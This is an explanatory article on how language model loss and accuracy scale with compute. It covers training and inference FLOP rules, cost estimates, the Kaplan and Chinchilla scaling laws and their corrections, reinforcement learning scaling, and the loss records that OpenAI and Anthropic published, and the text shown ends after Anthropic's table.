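# How Language Model Accuracy Scales with Compute, and What Large Models Cost to Build and Run

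## Parameters, accuracy and the cost of computation

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given some text, it computes a probability for every word or word-piece that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and predicts again. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this kind. Over the past several years, developers have improved these models in large part by making them bigger and using more computation to train them. Bigger models make fewer errors, but each further gain costs more than the last. A bigger model costs more to train, which happens once, and more to run every time it answers a question. These costs strongly affect which organisations can train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) and which can afford to run one.

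### Tokens, parameters and loss

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a model's size is its number of parameters. The smallest of Meta's Llama 2 models has 7 billion parameters, and some recent models have a trillion. Nearly all language models use a design called the transformer, in which most parameters sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. To make a prediction, a chip turns the text into lists of numbers and multiplies them by one matrix after another to produce probabilities for the next token.

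Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to improve the model's predictions, and developers track the improvement with a number called loss. Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) uses the example sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token, and a model gives "really" a probability of 5% after "I", "like" 20% after "I really", and "chocolate" 10% after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 3.0, 1.6 and 2.3, and their average, 2.3, is the model's loss on the sentence. A lower loss is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero. No model reaches zero on real text, because most sentences could continue in more than one way. Researchers call the part of the loss that would remain however large the model or its training data the irreducible loss.

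Some developers report the loss as log-perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 10, so this model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among ten equally likely tokens. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats the two measures as equivalent. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use perplexity to compare their models. Such comparisons need the same test text for every model, since code and ordinary prose are not equally predictable. They also need a correction for differences in how models split text into tokens.

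### Why accuracy is a different measure

Benchmark accuracy is the share of a fixed set of test questions or tasks that a model gets right. It is closer than loss to what users care about, but it can stay the same while loss falls. Suppose a model predicts that the most likely word after "I really like" is "you", at 25%, when the correct word is "chocolate". A better model raises the probability of "chocolate" from 10% to 20%. The loss on the sentence drops from 2.3 to about 2.1, but "you" is still the first guess, so a test that marks only the first guess shows no improvement. A little more training may then make "chocolate" the first guess, and the answer changes from wrong to right all at once. Loss also averages over every token in a text, including many that no test question would cover.

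A model's loss on unseen data and its accuracy on tasks tend to improve together. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained language models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, then tested them on chess puzzles. At each compute budget, the model size with the lowest loss on unseen games was close to the size that solved the most puzzles.

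The link between loss and accuracy shifts over time, though. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, examined 19 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and run) released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured accuracy with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among models with equal loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open-weight models improved overall. The sample is small, and the plausible range is 4.8 to 9.0 points. Still, a good part of recent progress evidently came from something other than better next-token prediction. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is, because it gives some real tokens a probability of zero.

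### How a model is made and used

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text and picks up most of its knowledge. In post-training, developers train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from worked examples, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful answers. In the chess experiments, the reward was 1 if every move in the puzzle's solution was right and 0 otherwise. Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference, or serving.

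Post-training now uses a significant amount of computation. For a chess model with 20 million parameters, Shen and colleagues found that the best share of computation to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total computation grew.

### Counting the operations

Engineers measure computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training compute is the number of FLOP used to train a model. "Compute" alone can mean an amount of computation or the chips that perform it.

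In a standard transformer each token meets each parameter once on its way through, and the chip does one multiplication and one addition for each meeting. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, already counted this way. Predicting a token therefore takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, the calculation that works out how to change each parameter so as to lower the loss. The online textbook chapter How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives its cost. For every matrix, the chip must do two more multiplications of the same size: one finds the adjustment to the parameters, and the other finds the signal to pass back to the layer before. That makes 4 FLOP backward and 2 forward, which gives two rules of thumb:

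training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

computation to produce one token ≈ 2 × active parameters

Some models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only some of the parameters are active for each token, and the training rule counts only those active parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the rule to a list of open models that includes Trinity Large and Qwen3-8B. Trinity Large has fifty times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B but took less computation to train. It has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and its developers trained it on 17 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Qwen3-8B has 8 billion parameters, all of them active, and its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

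The training rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. Attention takes more work as the text gets longer. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that the ratio of attention operations to all others is roughly the length of the text divided by eight times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token). For Llama 2 7B, with texts of 4,096 tokens and a width of 4,096, that ratio is one eighth. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) counted every component of the same model and found 12% more operations than the rule gives, and 20% more for the 70-billion-parameter version. Engineers also save memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again in the backward pass, which adds operations that the rule does not count.

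Reinforcement learning needs its own formula for estimating compute because the model has to generate practice answers before it can learn from them. For each token, Shen and colleagues count 2 FLOP per parameter for generating it, 2 for checking it against a reference copy of the model, and 6 for the learning step. The total is 10 FLOP per parameter per token, or 8 without the reference copy. The token count includes every practice answer, and developers typically sample several for each question.

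The inference rule is a poorer guide to cost than the training rule because it counts only arithmetic, and a chip serving a model often spends its time waiting for data from memory or other chips. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) presents a fuller model that includes the time to read parameters from memory and the delay when several chips exchange results. Providers batch many users' requests to share each memory read, but large batches do not remove the network delay. They can also store parameters with fewer bits (quantisation), which saves memory and time.

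Running a model can cost much more than its FLOP count suggests. At two FLOP per parameter per token, a million tokens from a 70-billion-parameter model take 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. On an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, that is about 142 seconds at peak speed, or 8 cents at a rental price of $2 an hour. The fastest provider on Nvidia chips in Erdil's 2024 comparison charged about 90 cents for a million tokens from Llama 3 70B. Erdil estimates the markup over rental cost at less than a factor of two, so most of the difference must come from chips that were not doing arithmetic at full speed.

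### From operations to dollars

Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks the development of AI, convert training compute into money with a short formula. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, state it as follows:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, and dividing by 3,600 converts seconds to hours. By the training rule, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to train a model with a trillion active parameters on about 17 trillion tokens. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 30% utilisation, the run would take about 94 million chip-hours, or 39 days on 100,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $190 million.

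Neither utilisation nor price is a settled number. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the group's methods, gives 30–50% as typical utilisation for large training runs. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for runs on the H800, a chip with the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and connections. As for price, $2 an hour was the general rate in 2024. By mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the average advertised rate higher still, at a median of $3.53. The same run then costs anything from $84 million to $661 million:

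| Utilisation | Chip-hours | $1.50 an hour | $2.00 | $2.74 | $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 187 million | $281 million | $374 million | $513 million | $661 million |
| 30% | 94 million | $140 million | $187 million | $257 million | $330 million |
| 50% | 56 million | $84 million | $112 million | $154 million | $198 million |

Other choices also change the cost estimate. In 8-bit arithmetic the chip's peak rises to 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and at 30% utilisation and $2 an hour the cost falls to about $122 million. Reinforcement learning raises the cost because chips spend much of it generating practice answers, at a utilisation that Denain and Wu put at 5–20% in their main text and lower still in their appendix. Newer chips also rent for more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts Nvidia's B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November.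 But they do more arithmetic per hour, so the formula needs their speed as well as their price. To compare fleets of different chips, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power.

Rental prices include the cloud company's costs and profit, so a developer that owns its chips pays less than the formula implies. Epoch AI has therefore also estimated the cost of frontier models by spreading the purchase price of the hardware over its working life, then adding the cost of networking and energy.

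The FLOP count may be the weakest input, because many developers no longer publish it. Epoch AI sometimes estimates it from the chip time used in training. OpenAI reported that ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 days of V100 chip time, and from the chip's speed and an assumed utilisation of 30%, Epoch AI calculated 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. For models whose developers disclose less, it has to guess the number of chips and the length of the run. It rates its figure for GPT-4 "speculative", meaning the true value could plausibly be about 31 times higher or lower.

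### Three bills

The formula covers only the cost of the final training run, which produces the released model. Before that run, developers also pay for smaller-scale trials, synthetic data, failed ideas and models that are never released. Afterward, they pay to serve the model. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training, only around a tenth of it for final runs, and another $1.8 billion on compute for inference.

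The final training run is a one-off cost, roughly known before the run starts, while the cost of serving grows with use. By the two counting rules, a model of any size uses more arithmetic in service than in pretraining once it has processed over three times as many tokens as it was pretrained on. A follower has the best chance of cutting the cost of experiments. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns from the frontier what works could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. One way to learn is distillation, or training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. All developers also benefit from algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that allows the same performance with less compute.

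### Kinds of evidence

Researchers measure how loss falls as model size, data and compute grow by training many models under controlled conditions. They usually fit a power law, in which each tenfold increase in one quantity multiplies another by the same factor. Most of these experiments are far smaller than a frontier training run, so developers' own loss records are better evidence of whether the trend has held for the largest models. Comparisons of released models relate training compute to benchmark accuracy, but the models also differ in data and methods, so it is hard to isolate the effect of scale. Researchers also run experiments at inference time to measure how much accuracy a trained model can gain when it uses more computation on each answer.

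Engineers measure the chips, memory and energy that a model of a given size needs, and economists use these figures to calculate when spending more on training saves enough on serving to cover the extra expense. Buyers can see from market prices what a given level of performance costs today. Development costs come from company accounts, which include the experiments as well as the final training run. Counts of models and chips, together with surveys, indicate who has the resources to train frontier models, and organisations that host models on their own machines can report what running one takes in practice.

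## Training experiments: how error falls as compute grows

To isolate the effect of scale, researchers train many models with the same design and training procedure, varying only the number of parameters or training tokens, and record each model's loss. They then fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results and use it to estimate the loss of models that are too expensive to train as experiments. Developers rely on these estimates because they can usually afford to train their largest model only once.

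### The first scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI set the pattern for these experiments in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained transformers of many sizes, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on WebText2, a collection of about 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. To isolate the effect of the amount of data, they also trained one fixed model on smaller and smaller subsets, down to 22 million tokens.

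Loss fell along a power law in each quantity, as long as neither of the other two was holding the model back (the sign ∝ means "is proportional to"):

loss ∝ parameters^−0.076

loss ∝ training tokens^−0.095

loss ∝ compute^−0.050

These exponents are small, so doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%. But the trend with compute held over eight orders of magnitude, and little else about the model affected the loss. Arranging the same number of parameters into more or fewer layers changed it by only a few percent.

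Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so with fixed compute, a developer can train a larger model only by using less text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew as compute^0.73 and the best number of tokens as compute^0.27. With ten times the compute, the best model would be about 5.4 times larger and trained on only 1.9 times as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Developers acted on this, training both GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, on about 300 billion tokens.

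Kaplan and colleagues also saw that their law had to fail eventually, because a pure power law heads towards a loss of zero, which no model can reach on real text. From a conflict between their equations, they estimated that the trend would break at or before roughly 10²⁴ FLOP and a loss of about 1.7, and they warned that these numbers could be off by a factor of ten either way.

### Chinchilla

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind gave different advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split of compute between model size and training data in three ways. The most direct was to fix nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and train models of many sizes on each. For every budget, loss plotted against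 model size forms a U-shaped curve, and the lowest point marks the best size. Smaller models lack the capacity to learn all they could from the text, and larger models use up the budget before they have trained on enough of it.

As the compute budget grew, the best model size rose as compute^0.49 and the best number of training tokens as compute^0.51. The other two methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46 for model size. In practice, this meant that doubling the parameters called for doubling the training text.

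The third method was to fit a single formula to all the runs:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by training on finite text. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. The formula also gives the best split of a fixed compute budget between parameters and tokens. The loss is lowest where αA ÷ N^α equals βB ÷ D^β. At that point, a 1% increase in size would lower the loss as much as the matching cut in tokens would raise it. The best size therefore grows as compute^(β ÷ (α + β)), which is close to the square root of compute when α and β are similar.

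Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the rule at full scale. They estimated that a model of 40 to 70 billion parameters would have made better use of the compute that trained Gopher. They trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 academic subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 of the subjects and worse in four. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Chinchilla was also cheaper to run because it had a quarter of Gopher's parameters.

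This was a strong result, but the comparison wasn't perfectly controlled. The team had also switched to a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters in response to each error) and slightly changed the data mix and the way of splitting text into tokens. It had only two comparable runs at that scale and none at intermediate scales.

### Why the two teams disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate schedule. The learning rate sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is, and developers usually lower it gradually towards zero over a training run. Kaplan's team used the same long schedule for every model, so models they evaluated partway through had not yet benefited from the final small adjustments.

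Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested that explanation and found it mostly wrong. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in more than 900 runs on two datasets. They began with a setup close to Kaplan's and corrected one thing at a time, measuring the exponent for the best model size at each step. They first aimed to reproduce Kaplan's uncorrected exponent of 0.88, because the published figure of 0.73 already included a correction for batch size.

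| Setup | Exponent, RefinedWeb data | Exponent, OpenWebText2 data |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Plus: count the operations of the last layer | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Plus: shorter warm-up | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Plus: learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Settings tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 |

Kaplan's team left the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, out of its operation count. This hardly matters for a large model, but in a very small one that layer accounts for most of the arithmetic. The team's warm-up, the opening stretch of training when the learning rate rises from zero, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, and at small budgets some models never finished it. The batch size, the amount of text used for each adjustment to the model's weights,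 was also so large that small budgets allowed only a few hundred adjustments. Hoffmann's team thought it essential to match the learning-rate decay to each run, but doing so changed the exponent by only 0.03.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, put more weight on how parameters were counted. Kaplan's team had left the embedding parameters, the table that converts each token into a list of numbers, out of model size. When Pearce and Song removed the embeddings from the Chinchilla formula and restricted it to Kaplan's range of sizes, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five models of up to 4.6 million parameters and got an exponent of 0.49 counting all parameters and 0.74 without the embeddings. Embeddings make up most of the parameters in such small models, so the counting matters more than it would in larger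 ones. In the larger experiment by Porian and colleagues, the counting error accounts for two fifths to half of the gap, and poorly chosen training settings explain the rest.

Kaplan's advice was based on quirks of small models, but developers applied it to models hundreds of times larger. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied Chinchilla's method in several ways and confirmed its advice to increase model size and training data together.

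### Correcting the Chinchilla formula

The Chinchilla paper also had a flaw. Its formula, with the published constants, implied that developers should use about 70 training tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla itself used 20, and the paper's other two methods agreed with 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues investigated this for Epoch AI in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). Without the original data, they recovered 240 of the runs from a chart in the Chinchilla paper, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour.

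They found two faults. The published constants were rounded, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflated the data penalty by about 13% for a typical run. The software that fitted the formula had also stopped too early, which Hoffmann's team confirmed. That explained why the original paper gave such a narrow range for the size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. By Besiroglu's estimate, anyone would need about 600,000 training runs to be that certain. The new fit was:

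L = 1.8172 + 482.01 ÷ N^0.3478 + 2,085.43 ÷ D^0.3658

With these constants the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, and all three methods agree.

### Ten times the compute

The corrected formula makes it possible to work out what extra compute buys. Take a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which needs about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The penalty for finite size is 482.01 ÷ (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478, or 0.0815. The penalty for finite data is 2,085.43 ÷ (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658, or 0.0752. Adding the irreducible loss of 1.8172 gives a total of 1.9739. Now multiply the compute by ten, and then by ten again, each time raising the parameters and the tokens by the square root of ten:

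| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 0.1567 | 1.9739 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.0546 | 0.0493 | 0.1039 | 1.9211 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.0366 | 0.0324 | 0.0690 | 1.8862 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the total loss by 2.7%, but it removes about a third of the reducible loss. The second removes about a third of what is left, so the reduction in loss shrinks from 0.053 to 0.035. At the 30% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour used earlier for illustration, the first increase adds about $10 million to the cost of the final run and the second adds about $100 million.

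How a developer divides a single tenfold increase in compute between model size and training data matters fairly little. Using the whole first increase for more parameters would cut the reducible loss by 29%, and using it all for more tokens would cut it by 27%. Over several increases, neglecting either one matters more, because the part of the loss that depends on it doesn't fall.

### The scaling paradox

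The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that curves like these show very poor returns. He starts from Kaplan's exponent of 0.05 and defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. Accuracy then grows as the twentieth root of compute, so the compute needed grows as the twentieth power of accuracy. Halving the loss doubles accuracy, which takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute.

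Ord, who calls the scaling laws proof of "poor but predictable scaling", finds the same pattern in released products. The steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each brought a visible improvement and took about 70 times as much compute. When OpenAI introduced o1, an early reasoning model, it showed the model's score on a hard mathematics exam rising in a straight line against compute on a logarithmic axis, so each equal gain in score required multiplying compute by the same factor. Ord grants that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three each year, but thinks they lower the whole curve without changing its shape.

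The twentieth power overstates the compute needed, because it comes from a formula with no irreducible loss. Pearce and Song compare the two versions: Kaplan's data gave an exponent of about 0.05 for the total loss, while in Chinchilla's formula the reducible loss falls as compute^−0.178. On that basis, halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute, so Ord is still right that lowering the loss takes a lot of compute. Ord also objects that loss in the Chinchilla results flattens out faster than a power law would predict. The irreducible loss explains this too, since a power law heading towards a floor above zero flattens out on logarithmic axes. Halving the total loss of a model like Chinchilla is impossible, because the floor is more than 90% of it.

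A common argument, made by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, is that a small fall in loss can bring a large gain in ability. They imagined adding a string of random tokens to every text. Every model's loss would rise by the same amount, and the percentage differences between models would shrink, but no model would become less capable. A model's distance from the lowest achievable loss is therefore a better measure of its ability than its total loss.

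Chinchilla and Gopher were trained with the same compute, so comparing them is a direct test. On Wikitext103, a standard set of Wikipedia text, Gopher's perplexity was 7.75 and Chinchilla's was 7.16, so Chinchilla's loss was about 4% lower. On MMLU, Gopher got 40.0% of the questions wrong and Chinchilla 32.4%, so a 4% lower loss went with about a fifth fewer mistakes. Hoffmann and colleagues caution that the perplexity figures may be affected because Chinchilla was trained on more text, which may have included some of the test passages. The result still supports the reply to Ord as far as ability is concerned.

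By the corrected formula, reducing the loss by the same amount again, starting from Chinchilla, would still take roughly 50 times the compute. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of the extra ability, and Ord accepts that financial returns could grow much faster than technical scores. Training experiments do not measure revenue, so they cannot settle that question.

Loss also reliably predicts ability only among models of similar design. In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary language models, which write from left to right, with diffusion models, which revise a whole passage at once over several rounds. All the models had 1.7 billion parameters. One diffusion design had a worse perplexity than the ordinary model but scored higher on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, after further training on examples. This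 is partly because researchers can calculate only an upper limit on a diffusion model's perplexity, and the limit differs from one design to another.

### Beyond the range of the experiments

The largest budget in Chinchilla's fixed-budget experiments was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is over 30,000 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues extended their estimates as far as a model of 10 trillion parameters. They noted that, at the top of their experimental range, the best model size had begun to grow more slowly than a power law as compute increased, and that if this continued, they might be overestimating the best size for larger budgets.

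Small errors in the fit matter more as the loss approaches its floor, the irreducible loss. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of the irreducible loss at 0.03, more than half the drop in loss from the first tenfold increase in compute in the worked example. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the original constants give a loss of 1.92 and the corrected ones give 1.97, although both fits describe the same experiments. That difference is as large as the drop from the tenfold increase in compute.

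Other formulas may do better. *Skaling* (2026) tests one that keeps Chinchilla's separate exponents for model size and data but, like Kaplan's formula, makes the effect of each depend on the other. On a large published set of training runs, its errors were about half of Chinchilla's within the tested range (0.41 against 0.77) but only slightly smaller far outside it (2.32 against 2.46).

The constants also apply to only one training recipe, so a different dataset or optimiser needs a new fit. Besiroglu and colleagues mention another team's finding that developers with better data should use fewer tokens per parameter. An experiment that holds the recipe fixed cannot predict the effect of improving it, so it could not have predicted the faster fall in loss that OpenAI and Anthropic recorded in 2026.

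The best split of training compute between model size and data also leaves out the cost of running the model. Training a smaller model for longer makes sense when it will save money on every answer. Qwen3-8B's developers used 4,500 training tokens per parameter, over 200 times Chinchilla's ratio.

### When the data runs out

The formulas so far assume that fresh text is always available. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters should train on 21 trillion tokens and one with 10 trillion parameters on 216 trillion. A developer that runs out of new text can reuse the same text, but a large model may then start to memorise it instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. This overfitting raises the loss on unseen text. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier found that a model eight times larger needed roughly five times as much data to avoid overfitting. The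 simpler Chinchilla formula does not account for this effect, so for a fixed dataset it always predicts a lower loss for a larger model.

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, extend the formula to cover this case:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h ÷ (1 + h)

h = a ÷ N^α + b ÷ T^β + c × N^γ ÷ D^δ

D now counts only unique examples, while T counts everything the model reads, including repeats. L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, and it keeps the formula from giving unrealistically high values for tiny models or datasets. The three parts of h are penalties for a model that is too small, for too little training, and for a model that is too large for its data. When data is plentiful and the developer uses it only once, the formula nearly reduces to Chinchilla's.

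The penalty for excess size limits how large a model should be for a given dataset. If a developer can train for as long as it likes on a fixed dataset, the training penalty disappears, leaving the penalty for being too small, which falls with N, and the one for being too large, which rises with N. The loss is lowest when N is proportional to D^(δ ÷ (α + γ)). Compute does not appear in that expression, so beyond this size only more data justifies a larger model.

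Bryant and Liu saw this in a small experiment on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The best model had about 250,000 parameters, and larger ones did worse even at their best point in training. They ran similar tests on photographs, physics simulations and simple children's stories, using about 206 chip-hours in all. They also fitted their formula to five sets of language model runs that other teams had published, holding back the runs that used the most compute or the most data to test how well it predicted them. Across all the datasets, their formula had the lowest typical error of the six they compared in 16 of 18 tests.

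The evidence is weaker for large language models. Only one of the five published sets included models trained on the same text more than once. Bryant and Liu's language experiment, on the children's stories, was one of the two cases where another formula predicted better.

In Bryant and Liu's cost example, with a fixed budget and free data, the best model has 5.2 billion parameters and is trained on 320 billion tokens for one pass. If every token costs as much as expert-written material, the best model for the same budget has 210 million parameters and is trained on 860 million tokens for about 1,250 passes. They chose the overfitting constants for illustration, so the example shows the direction of the change but not its size.

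### How reinforcement learning responds to compute

Reinforcement learning follows a different curve from pretraining. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study this curve, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They trained the model on maths problems with checkable answers. Every 100 training steps, they tested it on 1,000 problems held back from training, with 16 attempts at each, and recorded the share of attempts that succeeded.

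The success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, C is the compute spent, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the success rate rises. If B were 1, a model would have made half of its possible gain at C_mid, 91% at ten times that compute and 99% at a hundred times, so the last tenfold increase would add only 8% of the possible gain. In pretraining, each tenfold increase removes about a third of the reducible loss, but here the success rate approaches A, and more compute of the same kind does not raise that ceiling.

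Error falls predictably enough as compute grows that researchers can compare methods without running every one to the end. In one training run of an 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the remaining 50,000. Such predictions are useful because some methods that look better with little compute turn out worse with more.

Seemingly minor details can change the ceiling. The chips that generate practice answers and the chips that learn from them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using more precise arithmetic in the final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Other changes, such as reducing chips' idle time, mostly got the model to a similar ceiling sooner.

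The largest of these runs is small by frontier standards. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning on R1-Zero, a reasoning model, equal to only 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. They also report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3. Maths problems with a single checkable answer are also an easier setting than most real work, where it is hard to decide automatically whether to reward an answer.

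A larger model also raises the ceiling. Khatri's team repeated the training on a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters. According to an updated version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), this model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter one using one sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A developer that has reached the ceiling with a small model can therefore still gain by pretraining a larger one.

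## The loss records published by OpenAI and Anthropic

Training experiments stop far short of frontier scale. Until late 2026, outsiders could not check whether loss kept falling beyond the range of these experiments, because developers treated their models' loss as a trade secret. OpenAI published its loss record on 22 November and Anthropic published its own on 4 December, both to contribute to a debate about limiting the pace of AI development. Pachocki acknowledged that competitors can see more clearly from the figures where OpenAI stands.

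### OpenAI's record

OpenAI measured the log-perplexity of 13 base models, from GPT-3.5 to an unreleased model from November 2026. A base model has been pretrained but not post-trained. OpenAI tested every model on the same set of code, taken from its own codebase and kept out of the training data. The values are far lower than those in the Chinchilla experiments, mainly because code is easier to predict than ordinary prose.

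GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model, and 0.732 for the unreleased model. Perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same average uncertainty, fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2.1 for both GPT-6.2 Astra and the unreleased model.

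Most of the fall in loss is recent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They fitted two joined straight lines to the data, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

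The slow rate before the break averages one large drop and a long pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a loss of 0.876. GPT-5.5 only roughly matched it, so part of the 2026 fall returned loss to a level that OpenAI had already reached.

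The shape of the curve is uncertain for several reasons. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small, and Ord suspects that the shape is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it may not have corrected for the change. The newer method tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. Without a correction, GPT-4o's loss would look too high next to GPT-4's, and part of the long pause would be an artefact of the change, though this would not explain the fall in 2026.

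The test text consists only of code, so a developer could lower its model's loss on this test by training on more code, without improving the model's predictions of other text. Raschka expects some future gains in pretraining to come from choosing how much code to include in the training data.

### Anthropic's record

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law experiments and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered with Anthropic's own curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also gave scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table lists values that 机器之心 reported from the two charts:

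| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
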